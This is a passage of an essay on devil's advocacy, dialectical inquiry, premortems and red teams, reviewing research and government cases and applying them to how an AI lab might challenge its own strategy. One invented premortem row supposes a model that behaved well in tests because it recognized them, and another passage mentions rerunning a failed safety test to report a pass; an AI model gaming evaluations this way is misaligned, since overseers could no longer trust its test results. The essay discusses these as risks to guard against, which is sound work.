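The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587, as Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). The devil's advocate argued against making a candidate a saint, for example by claiming that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. Unlike the devil's advocate, who objected because the job required it, Hitchens believed his own objections and had called her a fraud. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

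Psychologists have compared sincere critics with appointed ones in experiments, and the sincere critics usually have the better effect. An appointed critic can still be much better than none.

### How the two main techniques work

In devil's advocacy, one person proposes a plan and an appointed critic searches it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies. The critic then writes a report or confronts the proposer in front of the decision-makers, according to the University of Udine's *Dialectical Approach*, a short guide to the method. In a common version for groups, half the members draft a plan, the other half criticize it, and the first half revise it until everyone can accept it.

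A lab might justify training a larger model by arguing that it shouldn't pause alone. The advocate might then ask what evidence there is that rivals would carry on, how long the lab could pause before its safety research suffered, and whether the same argument would justify continuing at any level of risk. She doesn't have to propose an alternative, which keeps the job manageable but lets leaders reply that every other option is worse.

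Dialectical inquiry makes that reply harder, because the critics have to produce a full plan of their own. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan and also suggest better ones. One team lists the plan's assumptions. A second team starts from opposite assumptions and builds the most convincing plan it can. The two teams then debate, the decision-makers settle which assumptions to keep, and the final plan follows from those. For a lab that argues against pausing alone, the second team's work might look like this:

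| Assumption in the house view | Opposite assumption | Resulting part of the counter-plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would continue if the lab paused | A pause by a leading lab would prompt governments or rivals to act | Pause for a fixed period and publish the evidence behind the decision |
| A lab that pauses can no longer do useful safety research | Existing models are enough for most of that research | Move staff and computing power from training to safety |
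| The lab's releases don't speed up its rivals | Each release sets off another round of competition | Leave longer gaps between releases |

The Udine guide considers dialectical inquiry more balanced than devil's advocacy, which tends to emphasize the negative. However, dialectical inquiry is harder to staff. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, doubted that a company would find employees willing to argue for the complete opposite of its plans. They suggested having two teams each prepare a plan and then argue for the other team's recommendations. At a lab, believers in the house view would then have to present the case for a pause, and nobody would have to volunteer as the opposition.

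### The same words from a sincere critic and an appointed one

In 1998 Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley tested whether someone assigned to argue the other side has the same effect as someone who really disagrees. They seated four people at a table behind partitions and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. The participants had to choose one of eight brackets of compensation for pain and suffering, ranging from $1–$75,000 to over $525,000. All of them favored less than $150,000.

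The messages each participant saw from the others were preprogrammed. They showed two of the other three agreeing with her. Depending on the condition, the third person agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

Afterward the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they weighed both sides. Those who had faced an advocate produced more thoughts supporting the low award they already favored. Nemeth concludes that people facing an advocate seem to convince themselves that they were right all along, the opposite of what the technique is for. But she compares advocates with sincere dissenters, so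 her results don't show that a group with an advocate thinks less well than a group with no critic.

The advocate may have failed because nobody knew what she believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) tested this in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed comments from a script. In one condition she was simply a dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate. The rest of the group didn't know her real view in one of these, knew she agreed with them in another, and knew she believed what she was arguing in the third. The participants then wrote down as many solutions as they could.

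People who had faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced any of the advocates. What the group knew about the advocate's real opinion made no significant difference. Even an advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere did worse than the dissenter, although both held the same belief and typed the same words, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the part.

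When an employee says she thinks the lab should pause, making her the official devil's advocate may weaken her dissent, even if her manager means to honor it, because her colleagues can then attribute her objections to the role. She will probably have more influence if she speaks for herself.

Scripts made these comparisons fair, but they also made the advocates less effective than they could have been. A good advocate answers questions, drops objections that have failed and follows up those that have worked, and a script allows none of this. The experiments are strong evidence that people listen differently to someone playing a role, but weaker evidence of how much a skilled advocate with a week to prepare could achieve.

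### Real disagreement among managers

Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer. A lab that did this in a risk assessment would commission the tests it expected its model to pass.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied this bias in 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations, who worked in groups of three. These participants were much more like a lab's staff than Asch's students were. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, while in others one member had disagreed with the other two. Only some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate, so the researchers could measure the effects of real disagreement and of the role separately.

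An advocate helped prevent one-sided searching, but real disagreement helped more. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identified confidence as an important part of the explanation. A manager who learns that a colleague has looked at the same problem and prefers another option has reason to be less sure of her own choice, and so to read the evidence against it. An advocate gives her arguments, but she still knows that everyone in the room agrees with her.

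Real dissent and an appointed advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied what stops groups from investing more in a losing course of action. They had groups of three make a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. The tendency to escalate was weaker in groups that had both a real difference of opinion and an appointed advocate. One plausible reason is that a lone dissenter finds it easier to keep objecting when someone else has a duty to criticize. The groups were not necessarily right to hold back, since persisting with a disappointing project is sometimes the best choice.

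A lab assembling a group to review a risk assessment should therefore start by including people who actually doubt it. If an anonymous poll shows that such people exist, the lab can ask for volunteers.

### Better than no critic

Older research on business strategy is much more favorable to appointing a critic. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups analyze a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or ordinary consensus. Judges rated the recommendations from the first two methods higher than those from consensus, although the consensus groups were more satisfied. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate challenged an expert's advice than when they relied on the advice alone.

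This may be partly because consensus groups underuse their members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with what its members could do individually. Groups using either technique made significantly better recommendations than their best member, while consensus groups didn't significantly outdo even their average member.

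This evidence is compatible with Nemeth's because Schweiger and his colleagues compared the advocate with a group that was trying to agree, while Nemeth compared the advocate with a sincere dissenter. If a group without a critic scored 50 on some measure of quality, one with an advocate 60 and one with a sincere dissenter 70, both sets of researchers would be right.

The studies also used advocates differently. In the strategy experiments, the group had to deal with the criticism before finishing its plan, whereas Nemeth's participants read some dissenting comments and could ignore them. Much of the technique's benefit may come from having to respond, which would explain why an advocate can improve a plan without changing anyone's mind about the underlying question. The technique is therefore more useful to a lab that wants a better safety plan than to one that wants to know whether its house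 view is wrong.

It is much less clear which of the two techniques is better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed the 52 studies that had followed Mason's and found that case and field studies in organizations support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favor devil's advocacy. The experiments mostly used students, and the field studies practicing managers. Fjermestad also notes that leaders were clearly involved in the field studies but not in the experiments. A company whose chief executive sets aside time for a structured debate may already be unusually willing to listen, so some of dialectical inquiry's apparent success could be due to the executive.

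Individual experiments have produced mixed results on which technique works better. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better than groups using dialectical inquiry. Chanin and Simko ran a business simulation with 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers. The dialectical groups invested more in factories and in research and development. Chanin and Simko interpret this as better long-term planning, but higher spending doesn't show that the decisions were better, and there were only two groups of managers per method. They also found that participants were more satisfied with both techniques than with consensus, contrary to Schweiger and colleagues' findings, and thought the debates exhilarating.

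Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, suggest that the answer depends on who is in the group. They gave 25 groups a messy planning task and assigned each group one of the two techniques. Each group's members were either all high or all low in cognitive complexity, roughly the ability to see an issue along several dimensions at once. Groups using devil's advocacy took longer to produce a plan but identified better assumptions. However, when members were low in complexity, devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations than the other combinations of technique and complexity did, and some members dominated the discussion. These findings are only a lead to follow up, because there were about six groups for each of the four combinations.

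A lab can reasonably choose between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on practical grounds. Devil's advocacy takes one capable person and suits a single decision, such as whether a safeguard is ready. Dialectical inquiry needs two teams and several days, which may be worthwhile once a year for the lab's basic strategy.

### Choosing the advocate and the moment

The advocate must know the subject well enough to find real faults, and must be independent of whoever wrote the plan. An employee whose next promotion depends on the plan's author will tend to find only small problems. A junior employee from another team may be free of that pressure but lack the standing to make senior people answer her. If nobody has both the expertise and the independence, two people can share the job.

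The role can be unpleasant. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study by the psychologist Jamieson and his colleagues, in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their sense of belonging. That threat is likely to be greater at a company where many of the critic's friends are colleagues and the critic is arguing against the company's reason for existing.

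Rotating the role spreads the burden and makes it harder to dismiss the critic as the person who always complains. It also gives more employees practice in arguing against the house view, and some may find they believe what they are arguing. But each new advocate has to learn how leadership defended itself last time. A written file of past critiques and replies would solve most of this problem.

Disclosing the advocate's real opinion made no significant difference in Nemeth's experiment, so a lab needn't require it. Letting an employee keep her opinion private protects her career if she secretly agrees with the critique, because she can argue it as forcefully as she likes without anyone being certain that she means it, though that uncertainty also weakens her argument.

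The critique should come before leaders have committed themselves. Once a chief executive has told the staff, the board and the press that a model is safe to release, an objection has to be far stronger to change the decision. The order in which people receive the plan and the criticism may also matter. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that it affects the results, and raised serious questions about how earlier experiments had set up both techniques. A simple precaution is to send decision-makers the plan and the critique together, in writing, with enough time to read both.

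Besides reading the plan, the advocate at a lab should also be able to question the people who ran the tests and read the raw results, including those that another team's security rules would normally keep from her. In an essay for The Point, the philosopher Agnes Callard defends the devil's advocate as someone who is "in the group but not of it". Callard argues that the advocate is well placed to hunt for information that members haven't shared, because she isn't trying to get on the same page as everyone else. This answers part of Nemeth's criticism, since a failed test result is just as bad whoever mentions it, even if an argument may lose force when the speaker is playing a role.

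### Language models as the advocate

A language model is an obvious candidate for arguing the other side because it can produce objections in seconds and has no career to protect. Researchers have begun to try this.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model played devil's advocate in groups where some members had junior roles. One junior participant said afterward, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." This resembles what happened in Asch's experiment when one confederate disagreed with the majority, and it suggests that even an artificial ally can make a dissenter feel less alone. But the effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant saw no point in spending energy on the AI if the outcome was going to be the same.

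The researchers also suggest how such a tool could succeed or fail over time. Moderate criticism would improve decisions, making people more satisfied and more willing to keep using the model. Too much would overwhelm them and make the discussion unpleasant, so they would stop using it. This is a hypothesis rather than a measured result, but most people who have worked with a habitual objector will find it plausible.

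*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes instructions for a gentler advocate, in a task where groups choose the best of several job applicants and not everyone has the same facts about them. The model identifies the group's current favorite and picks a rival candidate. It then addresses one participant and argues for the rival in no more than 75 words, using facts that participant has. It may not invent facts or say that some matter more than others. This is a sensible design for the problem Stasser and Titus discovered, because it prompts people to bring up what only they know.

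The instructions also forbid the model to state what type of intervention it is making. Given Nemeth's findings, an objection may well work better without the label "devil's advocate". A lab should still be reluctant to copy this feature, because employees who discovered that the company had been giving them disguised objections would have good reason to distrust its other tools, including any anonymous poll.

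A model could instead help a human dissenter. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) considers having a model supply counterarguments or mediate in groups where some members have more power than others. Mediation is attractive to a lab because the model could restate a junior researcher's objection in neutral language and so conceal who raised it. The objection would still be authentic dissent, provided that the others knew it came from a real colleague.

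It is more doubtful that a lab's *own* model could be an independent critic of the house view. The lab chooses the model's training data and which answers to reward. If staff who accept the house view judged those answers, the model may have learned to favor arguments those staff find reasonable. The lab also writes the prompt, and a manager who dislikes one critique can easily generate another. If ten teams consult the same model, they may get ten versions of one critique, which is much weaker evidence than ten people reaching the same conclusion separately. When the question is how dangerous the model itself is, the lab would also be relying on the system under investigation to help investigate it.

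A lab can test for the simplest kind of bias, which is that its model finds fewer flaws in the lab's work than in a competitor's. It could write 50 strategy memos, plant one serious flaw in each, and prepare two copies of each memo that differ only in whether the author is the lab or a competitor. If the model finds 40 of the flaws in the competitor's memos but only 28 in the lab's, it is biased toward the lab. Equal scores would be encouraging but wouldn't prove independence, because the lab's staff can only plant flaws they know how to recognize. Another developer's model might catch some of the flaws they don't. The lab could run an open-weight model on its own computers to avoid sending its secrets to a rival, although models trained on much the same text may miss many of the same flaws.

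A model instructed to disagree is producing assigned dissent, even if it is unbiased. It is probably most useful for drafting objections. If an employee reads twenty machine-written objections to the house view and finds one convincing, she can take it to leadership as an objection she sincerely holds.

### When the role has become a ritual

An organization can appoint a devil's advocate for every major decision and get nothing from it. The amount of work the advocate does is an early clue to whether the exercise is useful, because someone who spends days on a critique is likely to find something. Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that makes its people argue against their own choices. After researching and choosing a stock to buy, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, then answer questions about it. Nemeth contrasts this with chatting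 about the other side for ten minutes, and considers it about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without an actual dissenter. Her verdict is generous, since nobody in the exercise sincerely disagrees, and it rests on her description of one firm, not on an experiment.

The critiques' content can also suggest that the role has become a ritual, if the advocate only raises points leadership can already answer, such as the cost of a safeguard or the wording of an announcement, and doesn't question the main assumptions. At a lab, it would be a bad sign if the advocate went a year without questioning the claim that someone less careful would build the technology anyway.

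A lab should also count how often a critique changes a plan. If a competent critic should find something worth changing in at least one plan out of five, the chance that twelve plans in a row go unchanged is at most 0.8¹², or about 7%. After such a run, it is more likely that the advocates are holding back or being ignored than that the plans are exceptionally good. People can easily inflate the count with cosmetic edits, so someone should also read the changes.

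The most harmful sign is leaders citing the advocate as a reason for confidence. A chief executive who says that the strategy "survived devil's advocacy" is treating the exercise as a test, but it was a test only if the advocate could have won. In that situation, the role does more damage than having no advocate, because employees with real doubts may assume that someone has already raised them.

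It is unclear whether any AI developer appoints devil's advocates to challenge its house view. A lab that does could publish the critique, its reply and any change of plan alongside the decision. Announcing only that someone argued the other side would tell outsiders very little, because the statement would be true even if the objections were brief and half-hearted.

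## Imagining that the strategy has failed

In a premortem, the whole team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, so no one has to object alone as a devil's advocate does. The psychologist Gary Klein described the exercise in a short magazine article, *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), and project teams in business and government have since used it.

### The procedure

The leader briefs the team on the plan, then says that it has failed spectacularly. The leader must state this as fact rather than ask whether the plan might fail. For the next few minutes, everyone works alone and in silence, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Each person then reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, and they keep going around until they have recorded every reason. Afterward,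 the manager reviews the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, have run dozens of premortems. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a report by an association of such contractors, adds practical details. The silent writing can last up to 20 minutes, and the facilitator ends it when fewer than a fifth of the team are still writing. The team includes a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. Once the reasons are on the wall, the team works out a response to each one together, and people can put sticky notes on the three that worry them most. The session takes about three hours.

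Advice differs on who should run the session. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a technology company where the project leader ran it and read out his own reason first, to show that he wanted honesty. Koller and Lovallo, a McKinsey partner and a professor of business strategy, say that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. A lab could combine the two approaches by having an outsider run the session and an executive read first. The executive's answer can't change the other lists, which are already written, but it may change what people are willing to read aloud, and the lab could guard against that by collecting the lists.

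Having people write their lists first and then read them out until every item has been heard also helps with the problem that Stasser and Titus found, in which a fact known to only one person never comes up. The group will hear the fact if that person writes it down, but someone who knows only part of a problem often doesn't recognize that part as a reason for failure.

### Why pretending might help

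Klein's explanation is partly cognitive. Imagining that a future event has already happened, which is called prospective hindsight, seems to help people explain the event. Someone told that a plan has failed has to look for a cause, whereas someone asked whether it might fail can decide that it probably won't and stop thinking about it.

There is also a social explanation, which matters more for preserving dissent. A team is usually most harmonious at the start of a project, as McKinsey Quarterly points out, so raising a problem then can seem disloyal. In a premortem, the leader has already declared the plan a failure, so an employee who gives a reason is only answering the question. In *Strategic decisions*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Klein says that people normally show they are smart by coming up with a good plan, but in a premortem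 they do it by finding insightful reasons why the plan might go wrong.

McDermott (2023), who joined one of Klein's kickoff meetings as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to prove that a newcomer belonged. The incentive Klein describes was affecting the sort of person who usually keeps quiet. But people competing to be insightful may offer the cleverest reason for the failure instead of the one that worries them.

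The two explanations are hard to separate because a premortem adds silent writing and turn-taking to an ordinary meeting, as well as the imagined failure. Kahneman says in the same interview that he is surprised more well-informed groups don't begin by having everyone write their conclusions on a slip of paper. A lab that did only this might get a good part of the benefit.

Because everyone is pretending that the strategy has failed, colleagues also can't be sure that an employee means her objection, just as they can't with an appointed devil's advocate. This protects her but may weaken her case. The lab can learn some of what people really think by holding an anonymous ballot after the session, in which they mark the reasons for failure they believe and estimate how likely each one is.

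### Thirty percent more reasons

Klein cites one study in his article to support the technique. He writes that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found in 1989 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". EFCOG repeats the figure as an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

The 1989 study counted the reasons people gave for an event but did not assess how good those reasons were. In *The premortem*, Collins explains that Klein's sentence differs from the study's finding, which was that people who imagined an event as having certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Someone who would ordinarily think of ten reasons might think of thirteen, and the extra three could be the most important on the list or could be padding. The study also did not test the premortem,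 which Klein developed from the idea of imagining that an event has already happened.

The correct version of the claim is still mildly encouraging, since a longer list is more likely to contain the reason that matters. But it is no reason to believe that a lab's staff will be 30% better at foreseeing what goes wrong.

### What the later experiments measured

Most experiments on the premortem itself have measured confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (2010), Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested five ways of evaluating a plan. According to Collins, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu pandemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing either its pros and cons or only its cons. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most among those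 who had done the premortem.

That recovery could mean that the premortem group had found better solutions, but its confidence had also fallen furthest and so had the most room to rise. A lab should be wary of the same pattern, because a leadership team that lists fifteen dangers and then fifteen remedies may feel reassured before anyone has carried out any of the remedies.

In *Premortem*, a smaller study from 2020, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether people need to imagine failure specifically or whether imagining any outcome would do. They showed 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach at their university. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some imagined that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more among those who imagined failure than in either other group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing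 the premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing it alone. With so few people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference. But if the main benefit came from making it safe to speak in front of others, we might still expect to see some sign of it here.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose a team believes its plan has a 90% chance of working, and a premortem lowers that estimate to 65%. The new estimate is much more accurate if the true chance is 60%, but less accurate if the true chance is 90%. Neither experiment could distinguish these cases, because nobody carried out the plans.

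*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) came closer to testing premortems against real outcomes. In three studies and a pilot, with 937, 708, 615 and 85 participants, people predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Depending on the condition, they then imagined doing badly, imagined doing well, thought about the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who had done the premortem were also no more likely to take a later chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction.

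Some of that blame may have been fair, since nobody at home can control a basketball game. The participants also worked individually on their own goals, not in teams. The finding should still worry an AI lab, because its case for building dangerous systems already depends heavily on what its rivals would do. A premortem could leave its staff less confident but convinced that any disaster would be someone else's fault.

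A comparison with brainstorming gives better evidence on the quality of the ideas. Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, found the premortem superior in three of the study's hypothesis tests. As Collins describes the study, the researchers trained 101 experienced program managers and engineers in either the premortem or brainstorming and put them in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel of senior faculty scored each team's work without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they recommended better changes to the plan.

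The torpedo plan came from a real case in which something had gone badly and unexpectedly wrong, so the panel could also check which teams had foreseen it. The premortem teams did better at that too. Of these results, this one is closest to Klein's 2007 claim that the technique helps people identify the *right* reasons. But it rests on one historical case and at most 25 teams, and the advantage could have come from how premortem teams share ideas rather than from imagining failure.

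*Premortem light* (2016), a conference talk, reports an experiment that measured the performance of 48 army cadets at Michigan Tech as they worked through six field challenges in small teams. Each team used a quick version of the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, fixated less on one approach and made fewer errors, and they took no longer overall. Because every team tried both methods, differences in ability between teams can't easily explain the result. But the cadets learned within minutes whether a plan had worked, while a lab may need ten years to learn whether its strategy was sound.

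Data from real projects are plentiful but hard to interpret. EFCOG counted 1,232 risks from 39 premortems at Savannah River, an average of 32 per session. Projects later entered 425 risks in their official registers, 74% of them from the premortem and the rest from a later, more systematic review. However, the premortem always came first, so it was credited with every risk that both methods would have caught. EFCOG also counted the risks people named whether or not they came true.

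None of these studies measured whether a premortem makes a long-term strategy more likely to succeed. They also didn't measure whether it gets people to voice doubts they already had but would otherwise have kept to themselves, which is the effect that would matter most to a dissenter. The best evidence for that effect is one of Klein's stories. A team intended to give military planners advanced algorithms, and a member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers had already written a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

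A lab could test whether premortems bring out more of its staff's doubts than ordinary meetings do. It could first collect doubts about a plan anonymously, then hold an ordinary meeting with half of the staff and a premortem with the other half. If each half had submitted twenty distinct doubts, and five of those came up in the meeting but twelve in the premortem, the lab would have good reason to keep using premortems.

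### An invented premortem on staying at the frontier

The following example is invented, including the lab, dates and numbers, and its failure stories are not forecasts. The lab's house view is that it can make AI safer by staying at the frontier, since otherwise less careful developers would set the pace. Before its leaders decide whether to pay for a much larger training run, an outside facilitator asks twelve employees to imagine that it is October 2031 and the strategy has failed, leaving AI more dangerous than if the lab had never built a frontier model.

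The wording of that last clause matters because if the facilitator says only that the lab has failed, many people will write about lost customers and late products. The house view has to rule out a different failure, in which the lab hits every target it sets and still makes the world less safe.

After reading out their reasons and combining the ones that overlap, the employees are left with five stories.

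| Why the strategy failed | Early sign | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Each release led rivals to hurry out their own, and the race did more harm than the lab's safety research did good | Two rivals shorten their safety testing within three months of the lab's next release | Whether to release a model that is ahead of everyone else's |
| Paying customers used up the computing power that the lab had promised to safety research | Safety teams get less than their promised share two quarters in a row | Whether to start the larger training run before they have received it |
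| The lab always meant to slow down once the danger was clear, but by then it couldn't afford to | No version of next year's budget allows for the new model being six months late | How much to borrow, and how much cash to hold in reserve |
| The lab invented good safeguards and nobody copied them | A year after publication, no rival uses any of the main three | Whether to go on leading by example or to work mainly for regulation |
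| The lab's best model behaved well in tests because it could recognize them | The model breaks more rules in disguised tests than in obvious ones | Whether to let the model work inside the lab without close supervision |

The third story would probably not come up in an ordinary planning meeting, because nothing has gone wrong yet and raising it means doubting whether the leaders will be able to keep their word. Seeing it clearly also takes two people, one who knows the budget and one who knows when the lab is supposed to slow down.

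The first and fourth stories can easily become the kind of excuse that Gandhi and colleagues observed. "Our rivals were reckless" may be true, but it doesn't show what the lab could do differently. The facilitator should ask for the same story again with one of the lab's own choices in it, such as "We released the model in March, knowing that a rival would respond by cutting its tests."

An early sign is useful only if it is more likely to appear when the story is true than when it is false. Suppose the leaders think there is a 20% chance that their releases are making the race worse. They expect to see the sign with 70% probability if so and 20% if not. Seeing it should raise their estimate to 47% (0.14/0.30), and not seeing it should lower it to about 9% (0.06/0.70). If they think the sign is equally likely either way, they should choose a different one. They should also agree on these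 numbers in advance, because once a rival has cut its testing, it will be easy to find some other explanation.

People can invent five plausible disasters for any strategy, good or bad, so a premortem can't show that a strategy is wrong. The lab should therefore run a second premortem on the main alternative, in which the facilitator announces that the lab paused in 2027 and AI became more dangerous as a result. Leaders can then ask which set of stories is more likely and which has warning signs they would notice in time.

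### When the plan stays the same

The usual premortem comes too late to challenge a strategy. According to Koller and Lovallo, teams hold it after they have decided to go ahead, to reduce the project's risks rather than to reconsider it. Kahneman guesses that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted won't make anyone abandon it but will lead to small changes that everyone recognizes as improvements. He also says that leaders are interested in his ideas about bias but rarely want to apply them, because any new procedure would open their own judgment to question. He says they love the premortem, however. This may be because it leaves their decision alone.

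A lab that wants to test its house view has to hold the premortem earlier. EFCOG recommends holding it once people know enough about the plan to criticize it but before they commit to steps they can't reverse. Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* warns that people tend to avoid hard truths near a deadline so they can keep moving. But an earlier premortem may be less candid. Koller and Lovallo think people speak more freely partly because the project is going ahead regardless. An employee has more to fear from reading out a reason for the imagined failure if it could get a colleague's training run canceled.

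People in a premortem can also name only problems with carrying out the project. In another of Klein's cases, the problem was too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. At the technology company in McKinsey Quarterly's example, the biggest problems included getting resources and approvals from senior managers. These problems are useful to know about, but if people in a premortem on a lab's strategy name only late chips and slow hiring, they have tested whether the lab can carry out the house view without asking whether it should. People can go further when they feel free to. At one very large company, an executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar sustainability project by suggesting that interest had waned when the chief executive retired.

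Even a thorough list may not lead anyone to act. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. On average, each team found about 18 distinct reasons why its game might fail and about 17 ways to prevent it. One of the main dangers they identified was that their games were too complex, for instance because of too many levels, yet few teams scaled back their designs. They had written down the solution, but it meant giving up something they wanted to build. An AI lab that concludes it is moving too fast would be in much the same position, with far more money at stake.

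In *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) report better results from using the technique on American defense strategies. Miller led an outside red team that reviewed about two dozen military concepts, and they say the team learned something new from every premortem. They worried that opponents inside the government would use the results against a strategy, that the press or Congress would hear of them, and that some participants would try to weaken the plan until it carried no risk and had no point. They therefore held their premortems quietly, among people they trusted, and kept no written record.

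A lab would have similar fears about journalists and lawsuits. But without a record, nobody can check a year later whether the early signs have appeared or whether the plan changed. The lab could leave out who said what and record only each sign, the decision it bears on, and who will check it and by when.

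## Giving a standing team the job of finding faults

A standing red team keeps looking for faults over time, whereas a premortem takes a few hours and a devil's advocate returns to her usual work once leaders have decided. The team can build expertise, keep track of objections that leadership dismissed, and check whether the warning signs listed in a premortem have appeared. However, its members must keep working for the people they criticize, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism.

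### Models, risk assessments and strategies

At AI labs, red-teaming usually means attacking a model. Testers might try to get it to explain how to make a nerve agent, and if they succeed, the company can retrain the model or add a filter. Anthropic wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty program, which rewards people for reporting flaws. This work is valuable, but it seldom threatens the house view, because anyone can confirm such a flaw by reproducing it, and fixing it doesn't change the business plan.

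A red team can also attack a risk assessment, the company's written argument that a model is safe enough to use. The team looks for weak evidence, overlooked dangers and conclusions that don't follow. Reasonable people may disagree about whether the team has found a real fault, and accepting its criticism could delay a release.

Attacking the lab's strategy is harder still, because no test can settle whether the lab should be building frontier models at all, or whether the world would be safer if it paused. The executives who would judge the team's answer have also usually committed their careers to one side. A lab could employ a hundred people to attack its models without assigning any of them to question whether it should build them.

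### How government red teams have gone wrong

Armies and intelligence agencies have used red teams to test plans and judgments for decades, so their experience is a better guide to red-teaming a lab's strategy than software testing is. But the evidence is anecdotal. Cases tend to become famous because something went wrong, and no decision was made both with and without a red team for comparison.

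In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, use the agency's secret files to write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union's strategic aims. A presidential advisory board that thought the CIA was too relaxed about the Soviet threat had pressed for the exercise, and the organizers deliberately chose people who took a darker view. The panel reasonably complained that CIA analysts tended to assume Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But some of its estimates were far too high. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and they had fewer than half that. When it found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might have one that nobody had discovered. The findings soon leaked, and opponents of arms control used them for years.

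Team B's members believed what they wrote, so their dissent was authentic in Nemeth's sense. The problem was how the organizers chose them. A lab could make the same mistake by staffing its red team only with people who think its safety rules are too strict. They would conclude that its risk assessments exaggerate the danger. A team of only people who want a pause would be just as predictable.

A red team can also end up helping to promote a policy. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, set up the agency's Red Cell just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to write short memos with ideas that ordinary analysts wouldn't offer. In a March 2010 memo that WikiLeaks published, the Red Cell considered how to keep French and German voters from turning against the war in Afghanistan. It suggested, among other things, having Afghan women speak to European audiences. This is only one memo among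 many, but it contains no doubts about the war.

Other teams have found serious faults, but their organizations did little about them. Before September 11, a red team at the Federal Aviation Administration tested airport security by trying to get weapons and fake bombs past it. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, later told the 9/11 Commission that the team had succeeded up to 90% of the time and that officials had done little in response.

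At Millennium Challenge, an American war game in 2002, the organizers changed the rules after the red team won. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organizers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper gave up his command, complaining that the game had become scripted. The organizers had a practical excuse, since thousands of troops were waiting to take part in live exercises. A lab would be doing something similar if it reran a failed safety test with the successful attack ruled out and then reported a pass.

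Red teams have sometimes worked well. In 2007, American officials had photographs of what looked like a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, and the CIA asked a red team to show that it was something else. The team couldn't find another explanation that fit. The question was narrow, the team could see the evidence, and its leaders had a strong reason to want an honest answer, because the United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier over weapons that didn't exist.

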